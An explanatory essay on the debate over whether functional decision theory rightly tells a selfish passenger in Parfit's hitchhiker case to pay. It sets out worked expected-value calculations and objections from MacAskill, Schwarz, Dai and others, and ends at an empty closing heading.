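# Objections to functional decision theory's answer to Parfit's hitchhiker

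## The hitchhiker case and the argument that the passenger should pay

Parfit's hitchhiker is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given her desires and beliefs. A traveller is dying in a desert. A driver will take her to town only if the driver expects her to pay on arrival, and the driver is very good at predicting whether she will. Once they arrive, nobody can make her pay, and she gains nothing by paying. Under the two standard theories, causal and evidential decision theory, a self-interested traveller should not pay, so travellers who follow either theory tend to die in the desert. Under functional decision theory, a newer rival to both, she should pay.

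### Parfit's desert

The case comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight and the only other driver nearby is a stranger. He promises the stranger a great reward for a rescue, but he can hand it over only at home. He is "transparent", meaning that he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never knowingly acts against his own interests. Handing over the reward once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows that he would break his promise. The stranger can see this and drives off.

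Parfit considers whether the man could simply decide, while still in the desert, to keep the promise. He answers that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. To make the decision, the man must believe that he will not remain never self-denying, and Parfit assumes that he would believe this only if it were true. So a resolution will not save the man unless his disposition changes and he becomes trustworthy.

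Parfit uses the story to test what he calls the Self-interest Theory. According to this theory, each person's supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible, and it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. The man in the desert does badly by that standard because he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Parfit does not think this refutes the theory, since it implies that the man rationally ought to make himself trustworthy if he can.

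Paying afterwards would still be irrational on that theory. Parfit defends this combination with a second case, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly mad, so threats stop working on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, but irrational to invite the robber to go ahead, as he does under its influence. Parfit therefore rejects the principle that acting on a motive cannot be irrational if it is rational to give oneself that motive and irrational to get rid of it. He calls such cases "rational irrationality".

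Parfit makes a similar point about promises. Suppose the Self-interest Theory implies that people should believe it is rational to keep a promise even when doing so is worse for them. That belief contradicts the theory, so it is false if the theory is true. If the theory is not true, it cannot support the belief. Parfit leaves open that keeping such promises may be rational on other grounds, but he denies that the advantage of being someone who pays shows that paying is rational.

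### The version with prices

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagree with that inference. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives a version of the case in which the fare is $1,000, to be withdrawn from a cash machine in the city, and being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000. The driver cannot enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. The dollar amounts stand for utility, so they already reflect how much the passenger cares about money.

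In an older version by Yudkowsky, which appears on GreaterWrong's wiki page *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the fare is $100 and the driver is Paul Ekman, an expert at reading facial microexpressions. Both driver and passenger are perfectly selfish, which matters because an honest or grateful passenger has a reason to pay whatever the right decision theory is. In Yudkowsky's reference page *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, last updated in 2016, the driver also asks whether the passenger has really thought through what she will do. This question prevents her from getting a ride by sincerely intending to pay and then changing her mind at the cash machine.

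Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Once the passenger is in town, nothing she does can undo the rescue, so paying only causes her to lose $1,000. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected value. In the desert, learning that she will pay would be strong evidence that she will be rescued. In town she already knows she has been rescued, so paying is evidence only that she will be $1,000 poorer. She therefore refuses under either theory. A passenger who can follow this reasoning in the desert cannot honestly say she will pay, and 99 times in 100 the driver leaves her there.

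### What the passenger does differently under FDT

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision function wherever that function is computed or accurately modelled. A decision function is a fixed mathematical rule that takes an agent's beliefs, aims and observations and returns an act. The driver, if she predicts accurately, models the passenger's decision function in the desert before the passenger computes it in town.

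Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, yet it makes little sense to imagine the correct answer changing on one but not the other. They call this subjunctive dependence: two things depend on the same function if both would be different if the function's output were different. The GreaterWrong page places the model of the passenger in her own head. While talking to the driver, she forecasts what she will do in town, and the driver reads that forecast in her face. The theory's verdict on the hitchhiker relies on subjunctive dependence, but critics dispute whether such dependence is well defined.

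The formulas make the difference from CDT easier to see. Write V for the value of the outcome, ACT for the physical act and OBS for what the agent has observed. The agent picks the act *a* with the highest value of:

- EDT: E(V | ACT = *a*, OBS = *x*)
- CDT: E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*))

The last line omits the symbols for the agent's model of the world. The "do" operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable directly, recomputes whatever depends on it and leaves everything else unchanged. Under CDT the passenger sets her bodily act, which doesn't change the driver's judgement, whereas under FDT she sets the output of the function, and the driver's judgement changes with it.

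The second change is that the FDT formula has no "OBS = *x*" after the bar. The passenger's arrival affects only which output she sets, the one for "I am in town". She does not discard the cases in which she never got there. If she did, she would exclude every case in which the driver judged that she would not pay. She would then compare losing $1,000 with losing nothing and refuse like everyone else, even though the driver's judgement would still depend on her choice.

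This brings FDT close to updateless decision theory (UDT), the view that an agent should follow the policy that was best according to her prior, meaning her probabilities before she made an observation. A policy assigns an act to each observation she might make, and the prior here is the passenger's probabilities in the desert. In a comment on the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the researcher Abram Demski similarly describes UDT as ranking policies by their expected utility according to the prior. Yudkowsky and Soares note that their preferred formalization of FDT also chooses among policies, but that this makes no difference to the problems in their paper. It also makes no difference here, because the passenger has only one choice to make.

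### Working the numbers

Accuracy of 99% at detecting lies does not settle how often the driver mistakes an honest passenger for a liar. Suppose that she errs 1% of the time either way. Then, from the desert, the two policies are worth:

- Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

If the driver never doubted an honest passenger, paying would cost exactly $1,000 and the gap would be a little wider. For a passenger who is already in town and takes that as given, paying is worth −$1,000 and refusing is worth $0. The theories agree on this arithmetic but differ over which pair of numbers should guide a passenger at the cash machine.

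Paying can be the better policy even when the driver is much less than 99% accurate. If she is right with probability *p*, the policy of paying is worth −1,000*p* − 1,000,000(1 − *p*) and the policy of refusing is worth −1,000,000*p*. Paying is better once *p* exceeds 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.025%. A payer does $500 worse on average than a refuser if the driver decides by tossing a coin. Yudkowsky likewise remarks that the problem may be important even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces.

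On the same page he writes that a "timeless" agent pays even without being updateless. The term comes from *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), which describes a forerunner of FDT in which the agent represents herself as a computational process that may be correlated with others. Whether such an agent pays depends on the order of her reasoning. She might first treat her arrival as evidence that the driver probably read her correctly, then set her own output to "refuse" and recompute everything downstream, including her arrival. A driver who reads people correctly would leave a refuser in the desert, so she pays. If she instead sets the output first and then keeps only the hypotheticals in which she is in town, she dies in none of them, so she refuses.

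Even the first order has a problem, because what her arrival shows about the driver depends on how likely she thought she was to pay. If she was nearly certain that she would refuse, being in town suggests that the driver predicted wrongly, and a driver who predicts wrongly leaves payers behind. If the driver is wrong about 1% of payers and 1% of refusers, she pays only if she initially gave herself more than about a 1% chance of paying. The updateless calculation avoids this problem because it never uses her arrival as evidence.

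### The same problem with boxes

Much of the argument about FDT concerns a different puzzle, the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher. A predictor who is right 99% of the time puts $1,000,000 in a visible box only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, will leave behind a visible $1,000. The most common view is that an agent who sees the full box should take the $1,000 as well, and CDT and EDT both recommend this. Yudkowsky and Soares think the agent should leave it, which they call "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver.

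The payoffs bear them out. Adding the same amount to every outcome never changes which option has the higher expected value, so add $1,001,000 to each outcome in the desert:

| Hitchhiker | Payoff | Plus $1,001,000 | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the ride and pays | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | Box full, leaves the thousand |
| Gets the ride and refuses | $0 | $1,001,000 | Box full, takes both |
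| Dies in the desert | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 | Box empty, takes both |

The policy of paying becomes worth $990,010 and the policy of refusing $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same values for an agent who is sure to take both boxes when the large one is empty. (They print part of the second sum as "$110,00", apparently a slip for $10,010.) The proviso is needed because an agent facing an empty box could still leave the $1,000 and go home with nothing. An abandoned hitchhiker has no such option, but it is a bad option, so its absence doesn't undermine the comparison.

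Yudkowsky and Soares make another slip that could mislead readers about the theory itself. Their printed formula for this problem contains "OBS = full", as though their FDT agent, Fiona, conditioned on seeing the money. Their general definition has no such term, and they write that Fiona does not respond to observations by conditioning. Their calculation also gives weight to the box being empty, which conditioning would exclude. Read literally, the printed formula gives $1,000,000 for leaving the $1,000 and $1,001,000 for taking it, so Fiona would take both boxes. By the same reasoning, she would refuse to pay the driver. They must therefore intend the version in their calculation.

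Some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that framing explains the difference. Newcomb's problem draws attention to the money, while the hitchhiker case draws attention to the risk of death, and refusing to pay also means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to presentation deserve little trust. That seems fair, but the equivalence of the two problems does not by itself support paying the driver and taking one box. Someone who is more confident about taking both boxes than about paying the driver can conclude that a purely selfish passenger should keep her $1,000, and that the rest of us are inclined to pay out of gratitude.

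### Three arguments for paying

Yudkowsky and Soares make their positive case using Newcomb's boxes, but it also applies to Parfit's hitchhiker. They begin with precommitment, noting that a passenger who follows CDT or EDT would gladly sign a binding contract to pay if someone offered her one in the desert. If it is rational to bind oneself, they argue, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had, which saves the trouble and expense of a contract. They add that an agent who follows a correct theory should endorse following it, whereas an agent who follows CDT would, given the chance, modify herself to stop following it in future dilemmas.

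The step from binding oneself to acting as if bound closely resembles the one Parfit rejected with his drug example. One can also keep the commitment without claiming that it is rational to act on it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes a passenger who has resolved in advance to do whatever it would have been good to precommit to. She pays at the cash machine even though she regards the payment as irrational.

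Their argument from the value of information is that a fully rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. But an EDT agent facing the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. The desert equivalent is a passenger who must authorize the fare before she finds out whether she has been rescued. Under EDT she would authorize it, because doing so is good evidence of rescue. With the numbers above, the arrangement would be worth $979,010 to her. The argument counts only against EDT, because under CDT the passenger would refuse with or without the blindfold, since authorizing the fare still causes nothing but the loss of $1,000.

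Yudkowsky and Soares say that the argument from utility gives the other two arguments their force. Drivers pick up passengers who follow FDT and mostly leave the others, so the FDT passengers get more of what they want. They write that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were a different one. How to count "more utility" is in dispute, as is their claim that the hitchhiker case is a fair problem, meaning that its payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do and not on how she decides.

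Few critics argue from the hitchhiker case itself. Apart from quotations, MacAskill mentions it once, when he sketches an alternative that applies CDT separately to acts and to kinds of person. On this alternative, the right kind of person to be may be one who pays, although paying is not the right act. That is close to Parfit's verdict, but MacAskill dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" because he thinks the act is irrational and only the disposition behind it is rational. His main objection rests on a case with a bomb in a box and on the principle that an agent who is certain of the outcome of every option should take the best one, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), another attack on the theory, uses the hitchhiker to defend FDT, as a less contrived relative of the bomb case.

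In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz draws on blackmail, a prisoner's dilemma between twins and the transparent boxes, so his objections apply to the hitchhiker through its equivalence with the boxes. His version of the boxes differs slightly from that of Yudkowsky and Soares. His predictor fills the large box if she expects the participant to take only that box, but he does not specify that she predicts what the participant would do on seeing it full. The two cases match exactly only if that condition is added, because the driver cares about what the passenger will do once in town.

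## Is it rational to pay once the ride is over?

The most direct argument against paying uses Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle behind MacAskill's main objection to FDT. Expected utility theory is a tool for handling uncertainty, so in MacAskill's view an agent who faces none doesn't need it. Applied to the hitchhiker, the argument runs:

1. An agent who is certain of the outcome of every option should take the best one.
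2. At the cash machine the passenger is certain that she is safe, that paying would leave her $1,000 poorer and that refusing would cost her nothing.
3. So she should refuse, and any theory on which she should pay is mistaken.

One possible objection to the second step is that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of any fact about the world. MacAskill's first answer is that you are certain, in the sense that matters, of any fact that is part of your evidence. If that is wrong, he can restate the principle for agents who are almost certain. A one-in-a-billion chance that the passenger is hallucinating the city does not give her a reason to pay $1,000.

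MacAskill himself does not apply the principle to the hitchhiker. Those who do are mainly commenters on his critique, and they treat the result as a reason to reject the principle. One writes that getting out of the desert requires violating it. Another asks whether paying the driver is supposed to be a bad idea too, and a third suggests that someone who always obeyed the principle could never make a credible promise. These replies should sway a reader who is surer that the passenger should pay than that the principle is true, but they have little force against someone who agrees with Parfit that a disposition can be worth having even when acting on it is irrational.

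### A bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill supports the principle with a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted the agent would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note saying she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor. CDT and EDT both recommend Right, while MacAskill says FDT recommends Left.

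Let D be the amount of money that would be as bad for the agent as this death. Before the predictor acts, the two policies have these expected costs:

- Take Left: 10⁻²⁴ × D
- Take Right: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100, which is almost exactly $100

Left has the lower expected cost unless D is more than about $10²⁶. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), a reply to MacAskill, accepts the recommendation and says the answer "can only be left-boxing". That is too strong, because an agent who would accept no added risk of death for any sum of money takes Right under FDT as well. She also pays the driver, because the driver rescues only people who will pay. But hardly anyone has such values, since people accept a risk of death much larger than 10⁻²⁴ when they drive across town for a cheaper television.

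FDT also requires a far more accurate predictor to recommend Left in Bomb than to recommend paying in the desert. Suppose death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, as it is for the hitchhiker. Left is then the better policy only if the predictor errs less than about once in 10,000 times. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, like the driver, taking Left costs $10,000 on average and taking Right costs $99, so an FDT agent takes Right and pays the $100. In the desert, she pays the driver whenever the driver's accuracy is much above 50%.

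The bomb case also doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw, a question Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, raises in a comment on MacAskill's critique. If it saw an empty Left box, it took Left, and a real agent who finds a bomb there knows that the predictor made a mistake. The prediction then didn't depend on how she responds to the bomb, so she should take Right under UDT too. FDT and UDT differ from common sense only if the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. The hitchhiker case doesn't have this gap, because the driver clearly wants to know what the passenger will do in town.

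Even with the gap closed, the two cases differ in ways that matter:

| | Paying the driver | Taking Left in Bomb |
|---|---|---|
| How often an agent with this policy has to carry it out at a loss | 99% of the time | Once in 10²⁴ times |
| What she loses by carrying it out | $1,000 | Her life, to save $100 |
| What her situation suggests about the prediction | It was correct | It was wrong |

A hitchhiker committed to paying usually ends up paying, and she gets her rescue for a modest sum. An agent committed to taking Left in the Bomb problem almost never faces the bomb, but if she does, she dies and gains nothing from the policy.

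Guaranteed Payoffs implies that someone who takes Right in Bomb must also refuse to pay the driver, because the principle ignores how the agent got into her situation and how much she stands to lose. But the horror of Bomb is weak evidence for such a broad principle. A commenter on MacAskill's critique argues that people think badly about tiny chances of terrible outcomes, and suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Left is then the better policy if the predictor errs less than about 9% of the time. An agent who sees the fine and still takes Left loses $900 more than she would by taking Right, which looks odd, but no odder than paying the driver.

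A middle position is to follow the policy that was best beforehand as long as events go roughly as expected under it, and to drop it once they clearly do not. Someone who reasons this way pays the driver and takes Right in Bomb. One drawback is that a good predictor will foresee this, so the agent will nearly always find a bomb and lose $100. The position also gives up the general claim that the best policy determines the right act, which FDT's argument for paying relies on. So someone who rejects FDT because of Bomb can still pay the driver, but she needs another reason for doing so.

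### A good bet that lost

Demski replies in the comments on MacAskill's critique that a choice should be judged by the prior, which makes Left an excellent bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one. He compares an agent who meets the bomb and complains that Left now looks irrational to a gambler who complains about a sound bet after seeing how the dice fell. He accepts a version of Guaranteed Payoffs for problems with no uncertainty even in the prior. The hitchhiker problem isn't one of them, because in the desert the passenger doesn't know whether the driver will take her.

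Demski adds that ordinary game theory can explain this without exotic logic. If a problem is drawn as a tree of moves, one standard for a complete strategy is that it does best from the root. A stricter standard, subgame optimality, also requires every later choice to be best from the point where the agent makes it. Demski matches FDT to the first standard, under which the passenger pays, and CDT to the second, under which the passenger does not.

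MacAskill objects that judging by the prior would make people ignore what they learn. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, then tasted both and found she prefers hummus. Avocado is better according to her prior, yet she should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that the prior is used to rank policies, and "eat whichever you turn out to like" ranks above "eat avocado regardless". This seems right. The passenger can also respond to what she learns in town, but her arrival isn't a reason to refuse to pay, because a policy of refusing on arrival would probably have kept her from arriving.

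The comparison with gambling is less convincing. A gambler who has lost has no decision left to make, whereas the passenger still has the $1,000 and can choose whether to pay. A comparison by Vaniver, a commenter who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the same weakness. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* quotes with approval his claim that criticizing the choice of Left in Bomb is like calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. Those people couldn't get off the plane, but the agent in Bomb can still take the other box.

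Vaniver has a better example in the same comment on MacAskill's critique. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin, her two dollars against one of yours. Nobody can make the loser pay, and when the predictor loses, she pays only if she predicts that you would have paid if you had lost. Someone who pays after losing gains 50 cents a round on average. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs never pays after losing, so the predictor never pays them either. Here the agent does have a choice after the coin lands, as the passenger does in town. The example shows that someone who follows the principle gives up this gain, but a defender can accept that and still hold that paying after a loss is irrational. Vaniver himself says that considering everything connected with a choice, rather than only its effects, needs a justification, and that the case for it has not been as compelling as he would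 like.

### Blackmail, and passengers who might not be real

Schwarz reaches a similar conclusion using a blackmail case. A man has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She predicts who pays extremely well, though not infallibly, and the man is certain he will never face anything like this again. Under FDT he should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane because the man is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail "isn't on the table".

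A commenter objects that FDT's verdict depends on how often the blackmailer errs. If ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, and she misjudges payers and refusers equally often, refusing is the better policy only if she errs less than about once in 100,000 times. Schwarz replies that a blackmailer could be that reliable, which is all his argument requires.

The objection applies to the hitchhiker with little change, since by the time the passenger reaches the cash machine, being left in the desert is no longer a possible outcome. The word "insane" fits less well, however. The blackmail victim resembles the agent in Bomb, because a policy of refusing should have kept him out of trouble and didn't. The passenger's policy has worked, at a cost of $1,000. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. His own verdict rests on his general view that the events leading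 up to a situation are irrelevant to what one should do in it, and someone who already thinks the passenger should pay will not accept that view.

The LessWrong user dxu, quoted in the comments on Schwarz's post, disputes the assumption that the victim is real. The story could equally describe a hypothetical version of him that the blackmailer considers when deciding whether to make her threat. According to dxu, the victim's decision determines which he is. If he pays, he is almost certainly real, but if he refuses, he is very likely hypothetical, part of a world that rarely comes about. By the same reasoning, a passenger who refuses to pay at the cash machine probably exists only in the driver's expectations.

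Schwarz answers that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical. He roughly understands dxu's point but finds no argument that it bears on rational choice. Taken literally, Schwarz's claim is right, at least for ordinary predictors. A driver who predicts by reading faces does not create a second passenger, so the woman at the cash machine has no reason to doubt that she is real.

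The second step of the argument from Guaranteed Payoffs would fail if the driver ran a detailed simulation, because the passenger could then wonder whether she was inside it. Suppose the driver never errs and the passenger cares what happens to the real traveller. If she is real, paying wastes $1,000. If she is simulated, refusing leaves the real traveller to die, which is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Paying is then better if she thinks the chance that she is simulated is more than about one in 1,000, and she can reach that result with CDT.

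Dai's main objection concerns what the agent is assumed to care about. A strictly selfish person cares only about herself, whether she is real or a simulation. She can reason that if she is a simulation, she will vanish as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will kill her. She therefore takes Right, and in the hitchhiker case she would refuse to pay. UDT cannot represent these values, because it ranks whole histories of the world and has no way to mark one person in them as "me". In effect it makes an agent altruistic towards her copies. Dai sees this as more of a problem for applying UDT to humans, who plausibly have such values, than to AI systems, which need not have them.

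Another commenter on MacAskill's critique replied that even this person would want to commit to taking Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but pointed out that she could say she had made no such commitment. He did not know how to reply to that unless this kind of selfishness is somehow mistaken. The other commenter conceded that taking Right would then be rational.

The objection is much weaker if the driver reads faces. There is then only one passenger, and both the life at stake in the desert and the money at stake in town are hers, so ordinary selfishness is enough for her to care about both. To refuse to pay on Dai's grounds, she would have to stop caring, once rescued, about how she fares in the cases where the driver leaves her behind. Whether she should stop caring is the original dispute about updating, restated in terms of values.

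### Being trustworthy without FDT

Critics of FDT can reject the payment and still endorse the character that gets the passenger rescued. MacAskill's alternative separates the right kind of person from the right act. It is part of a "global" theory, which applies expected utility to anything one might evaluate, including rules. The right option in each category is the one that maximizes expected utility, and he prefers to measure this causally. The passenger's trustworthy character causes the driver to take her, so CDT can approve of the character and still condemn the payment, without supposing that a mathematical function returns a different output.

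The global theory has an awkward result for the passenger, though, because doing the right thing at the cash machine shows that she isn't the right sort of person. Demski makes a related point in his comments on MacAskill's critique. A global theory can also evaluate the output of the agent's algorithm for a given input. If changing that output also changes the prediction, the best output is Left in Bomb and "pay" in town, so the global theory already includes FDT's verdict as one of its evaluations. MacAskill can accept that and still say that the act is wrong, but the remaining disagreement is then partly over which evaluation should guide the passenger. Demski thinks the levels should agree, with the best decision procedures choosing the best policies and the best policies choosing the best acts, while MacAskill sees no need for them to agree.

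Schwarz would change what the agent wants. A blackmail victim with enough pride would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than pay, so refusing is rational for him under CDT, and a good predictor won't blackmail him. Similarly, a passenger who cares about the driver, or about keeping her word, enough to outweigh the $1,000 has an ordinary causal reason to pay, and the driver can see this in her face. Schwarz says that if he were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build one that followed CDT and cared about others.

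This probably describes most people who would actually pay, but it doesn't answer the puzzle, which stipulates that the passenger is selfish. A commenter objects that changing the agent's values to fix her choices abandons the distinction between goals and strategies. But Schwarz does not offer this account as a proof that the selfish passenger should pay. He grants that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime in a world like ours if they followed FDT, but says this doesn't persuade him that FDT's recommendations are correct. The two kinds of passenger would also behave differently if the driver picked up everyone she met. A passenger who cares about the driver may still pay, whereas a selfish passenger who follows FDT would not.

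### Binding and commitment

A passenger might also bind herself in advance to pay. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz discusses an agent who can turn her future self into an automaton that carries out a plan. If she knows about the prediction before it happens, he thinks it uncontroversial that she should bind herself to the profitable act. When the time comes, she "blindly" executes the plan without deciding to perform the act. For the hitchhiker, this means that a rational passenger may well end up paying, though she cannot rationally decide to pay. Schwarz's position is close to Parfit's, except that the passenger makes no choice in town, and therefore no irrational choice.

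A passenger can't bind herself in the desert to pay if she learns about the driver's prediction too late. A commenter on MacAskill's critique imagines a passenger who wakes up after the driver has already decided to save her, and only then considers whether to pay. He compares her to an agent in Bomb who knows that the predictor said "Right" without simulating her, and who he thinks should take Right. The comparison suggests that the passenger may keep her money. Under FDT, however, she should pay if the driver based the decision on a forecast of what she would conclude on waking, even though she has never considered the question before. She has no such reason to pay if the driver acted out of pity. The fact that the driver has already decided isn't enough to excuse her, since that is true for every passenger in town.

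One could try to cover such cases by committing now to every act of this kind. Schwarz doubts that this is wise and gives a counterexample called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon puts a million dollars in an opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem, and everyone may take that box together with a visible $1,000. People committed to taking one box in the ordinary problem leave with $1,000, and the others leave with $1,001,000. The equivalent in Parfit's case is a driver who rescues only people who would refuse to pay an ordinary driver. Schwarz thinks that without more information about the world, nobody can say which kind of predictor they are more likely to meet.

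A reader comments that people constantly decide whom to trust by judging character, as Parfit's driver does, and that vengeful demons are rare. That seems true of human life. It supports becoming a person who pays, but Schwarz could accept this without agreeing that paying is a rational choice. In his reply, he returns to the point that real people value integrity, morality and their reputation, and he wonders how much of the case for FDT depends on treating utility as a matter of money or years in prison.

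*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, posted in July 2026, tries to settle the dispute using the general kind of binding. Its author calls the resolution to do whatever it would have been good to precommit to the "great commitment", and presents keeping it as loyalty to one's past self. He argues that it leads to the same acts as FDT, including taking Left in Bomb, without claiming that those acts are rational or that they change the past. The proposal still differs from FDT in the case of a passenger who never made the great commitment. She has no past promise to be loyal to, but under FDT she should pay anyway.

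In the comments, Dai objects to giving up the word "rational". He would first want to rule out a more elegant account in which people should always do what is rational and never need to force their future selves to be irrational. The proposer replies that rationality might have two facets, one concerned with decisions and one with commitments. He does not think the reframing ultimately works, but offers it to help both sides get past their first disagreement. He thinks FDT's defenders are closer to the truth.

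## Do passengers who pay do better, and is the case a fair test?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the grounds that people who follow it get more of what they want. Whether the hitchhiker case supports this argument depends on which passengers one counts. Suppose 2,000 selfish travellers need a ride, 1,000 who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse, and the driver misjudges 1% of each group.

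| | 1,000 who would pay | 1,000 who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Number who reach town | 990 | 10 |
| Average result for those in town | −$1,000 | $0 |
| Average result for the whole group | −$10,990 | −$990,000 |

Refusers do better by $1,000 among people already in town, but payers do better by $979,010 among everyone who needed a ride. The first comparison leaves out the 990 refusers and 10 payers who died.

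Schwarz prefers a measure like the first. In comments on his post from January 2019, he grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he thinks a somewhat better test is to put each theory through a wide range of decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about", and on that test selfish CDT agents generally do better. He adds that he can't prove his test is the right one. It is attractive because the result depends only on the choice the passenger actually has. But it treats refusers in town as no rarer than payers, when only one in a hundred of the passengers this driver delivers is a refuser.

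### Results over a lifetime

One could also compare how agents do over their whole lives, as an engineer would when choosing a decision rule before building an agent. Schwarz agrees that this comparison is sensible, but says FDT agents would not necessarily do best, since someone might punish agents for using FDT.

Whether payers do better than refusers depends on which drivers they are likely to meet. Suppose some drivers are perverse, as in Newcomb's Revenge, and rescue only refusers. They charge nothing and also err 1% of the time. With a perverse driver, being a refuser is worth $980,000 more than being a payer. With an ordinary driver, being a payer is worth $979,010 more. Being a payer is therefore better as long as the share of perverse drivers is below a threshold just under half. A traveller who followed UDT and knew the proportions would take this into account, because both kinds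 of driver base their decision on whether she would pay an ordinary driver. But she could do nothing about a driver who hated UDT itself and left its followers behind whatever they would do in town.

MacAskill complains in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between several measures of how well an agent does, including average results if a problem is repeated, results "in expectation", and results in possible worlds the agent isn't in. He thinks they mostly mean the decision procedure that would bring an agent the most utility over her lifetime. In that case, he says, FDT isn't a rival to CDT and EDT, which are meant as accounts of which acts are right. He compares the difference to chess, where checkmate settles who has won, but a player needs rules of thumb to get there, such as not bringing the queen out too early.

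He also argues that the best procedure depends on what the world is like and what one knows about it. In reply to the argument about the beloved daughter, he says he would want her to follow a different procedure if people burned followers of FDT at the stake. He would also want her to follow CDT if he already knew what was in the boxes and she didn't. In the hitchhiker case, the equivalent is a father who learns by phone that his daughter has reached town. Before the call he hopes she is someone who pays, but afterwards, if he cares only about her interests, as she does, he hopes she keeps the $1,000.

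Another of MacAskill's examples works less well. He says that if his daughter might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she followed EDT. He seems to be thinking of the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking is harmless but a hidden condition causes both cancer and a love of smoking. A commenter objects that she either has the gene or doesn't, and her decision theory can't change that. That seems right. If someone assigned decision theories at random, people who got EDT would develop cancer as often as anyone else and would miss out on the pleasure of smoking. But if someone made travellers payers or refusers at random, the driver would rescue 99% of the payers and 1% of the refusers. Being a payer therefore causes a traveller to do better, and a follower of CDT can accept this without any new theory of counterfactuals.

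However, this result is about payers, and following FDT is only one way to be a payer. MacAskill notes that nobody could run CDT, EDT or FDT at every moment, and that he uses rough rules that take much less calculation. A traveller who keeps her promises out of habit gets the same ride as one who follows FDT, and so does a follower of CDT who finds a way to bind herself to pay while still in the desert. In the discussion of a June 2026 attack on FDT, one participant asked why "decide to follow FDT" should be an option in such comparisons if other ways of binding oneself are not. If travellers can't change how they will behave in town, nobody can adopt FDT in time to be rescued. If they can, CDT also recommends that they change.

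### Two wordings of "fair"

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory wins everywhere. They imagine a rule of picking whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who rewards only agents who follow it. The rule's success there is no reason to adopt it. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems. By their informal definition, a problem is fair if the agent has accurate beliefs and how well she does depends "only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand". They haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses.

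On a strict reading of those words, the hitchhiker case isn't fair. A refuser whom the driver leaves in the desert never reaches the cash machine, so she never actually refuses to pay. She may have said exactly what a payer would have said, but she dies because of what she would have done later. Newcomb's original problem is fairer by this standard, because everyone in it gets to choose between one box and two.

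The draft that Schwarz refereed was worded more broadly and let the outcome depend on the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior". The hitchhiker case passes that test. Two travellers who would do the same thing in town have the same prospects, and the driver doesn't care whether a payer is moved by FDT, honesty or habit. The condition about accurate beliefs matters here too, because a driver who detects lies is reading what the traveller believes about herself, and a refuser who sincerely expected to pay would get a ride. If her beliefs about herself are accurate, her promise to pay is sincere exactly when she would pay.

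Even the broader wording doesn't specify where "the dilemma at hand" begins. A defender of CDT can say it begins at the cash machine, where the outcome depends only on what the passenger does and a CDT agent ends up $1,000 richer than an FDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say it is unfair to punish an agent in one problem for behaving rationally in another, and the defender can say the driver does this. To answer, Yudkowsky and Soares have to treat the desert and the town as parts of one problem. That is natural enough, since the driver is predicting this very payment, but whether the two are one problem is close to what the two sides disagree about.

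### Whose measure of success?

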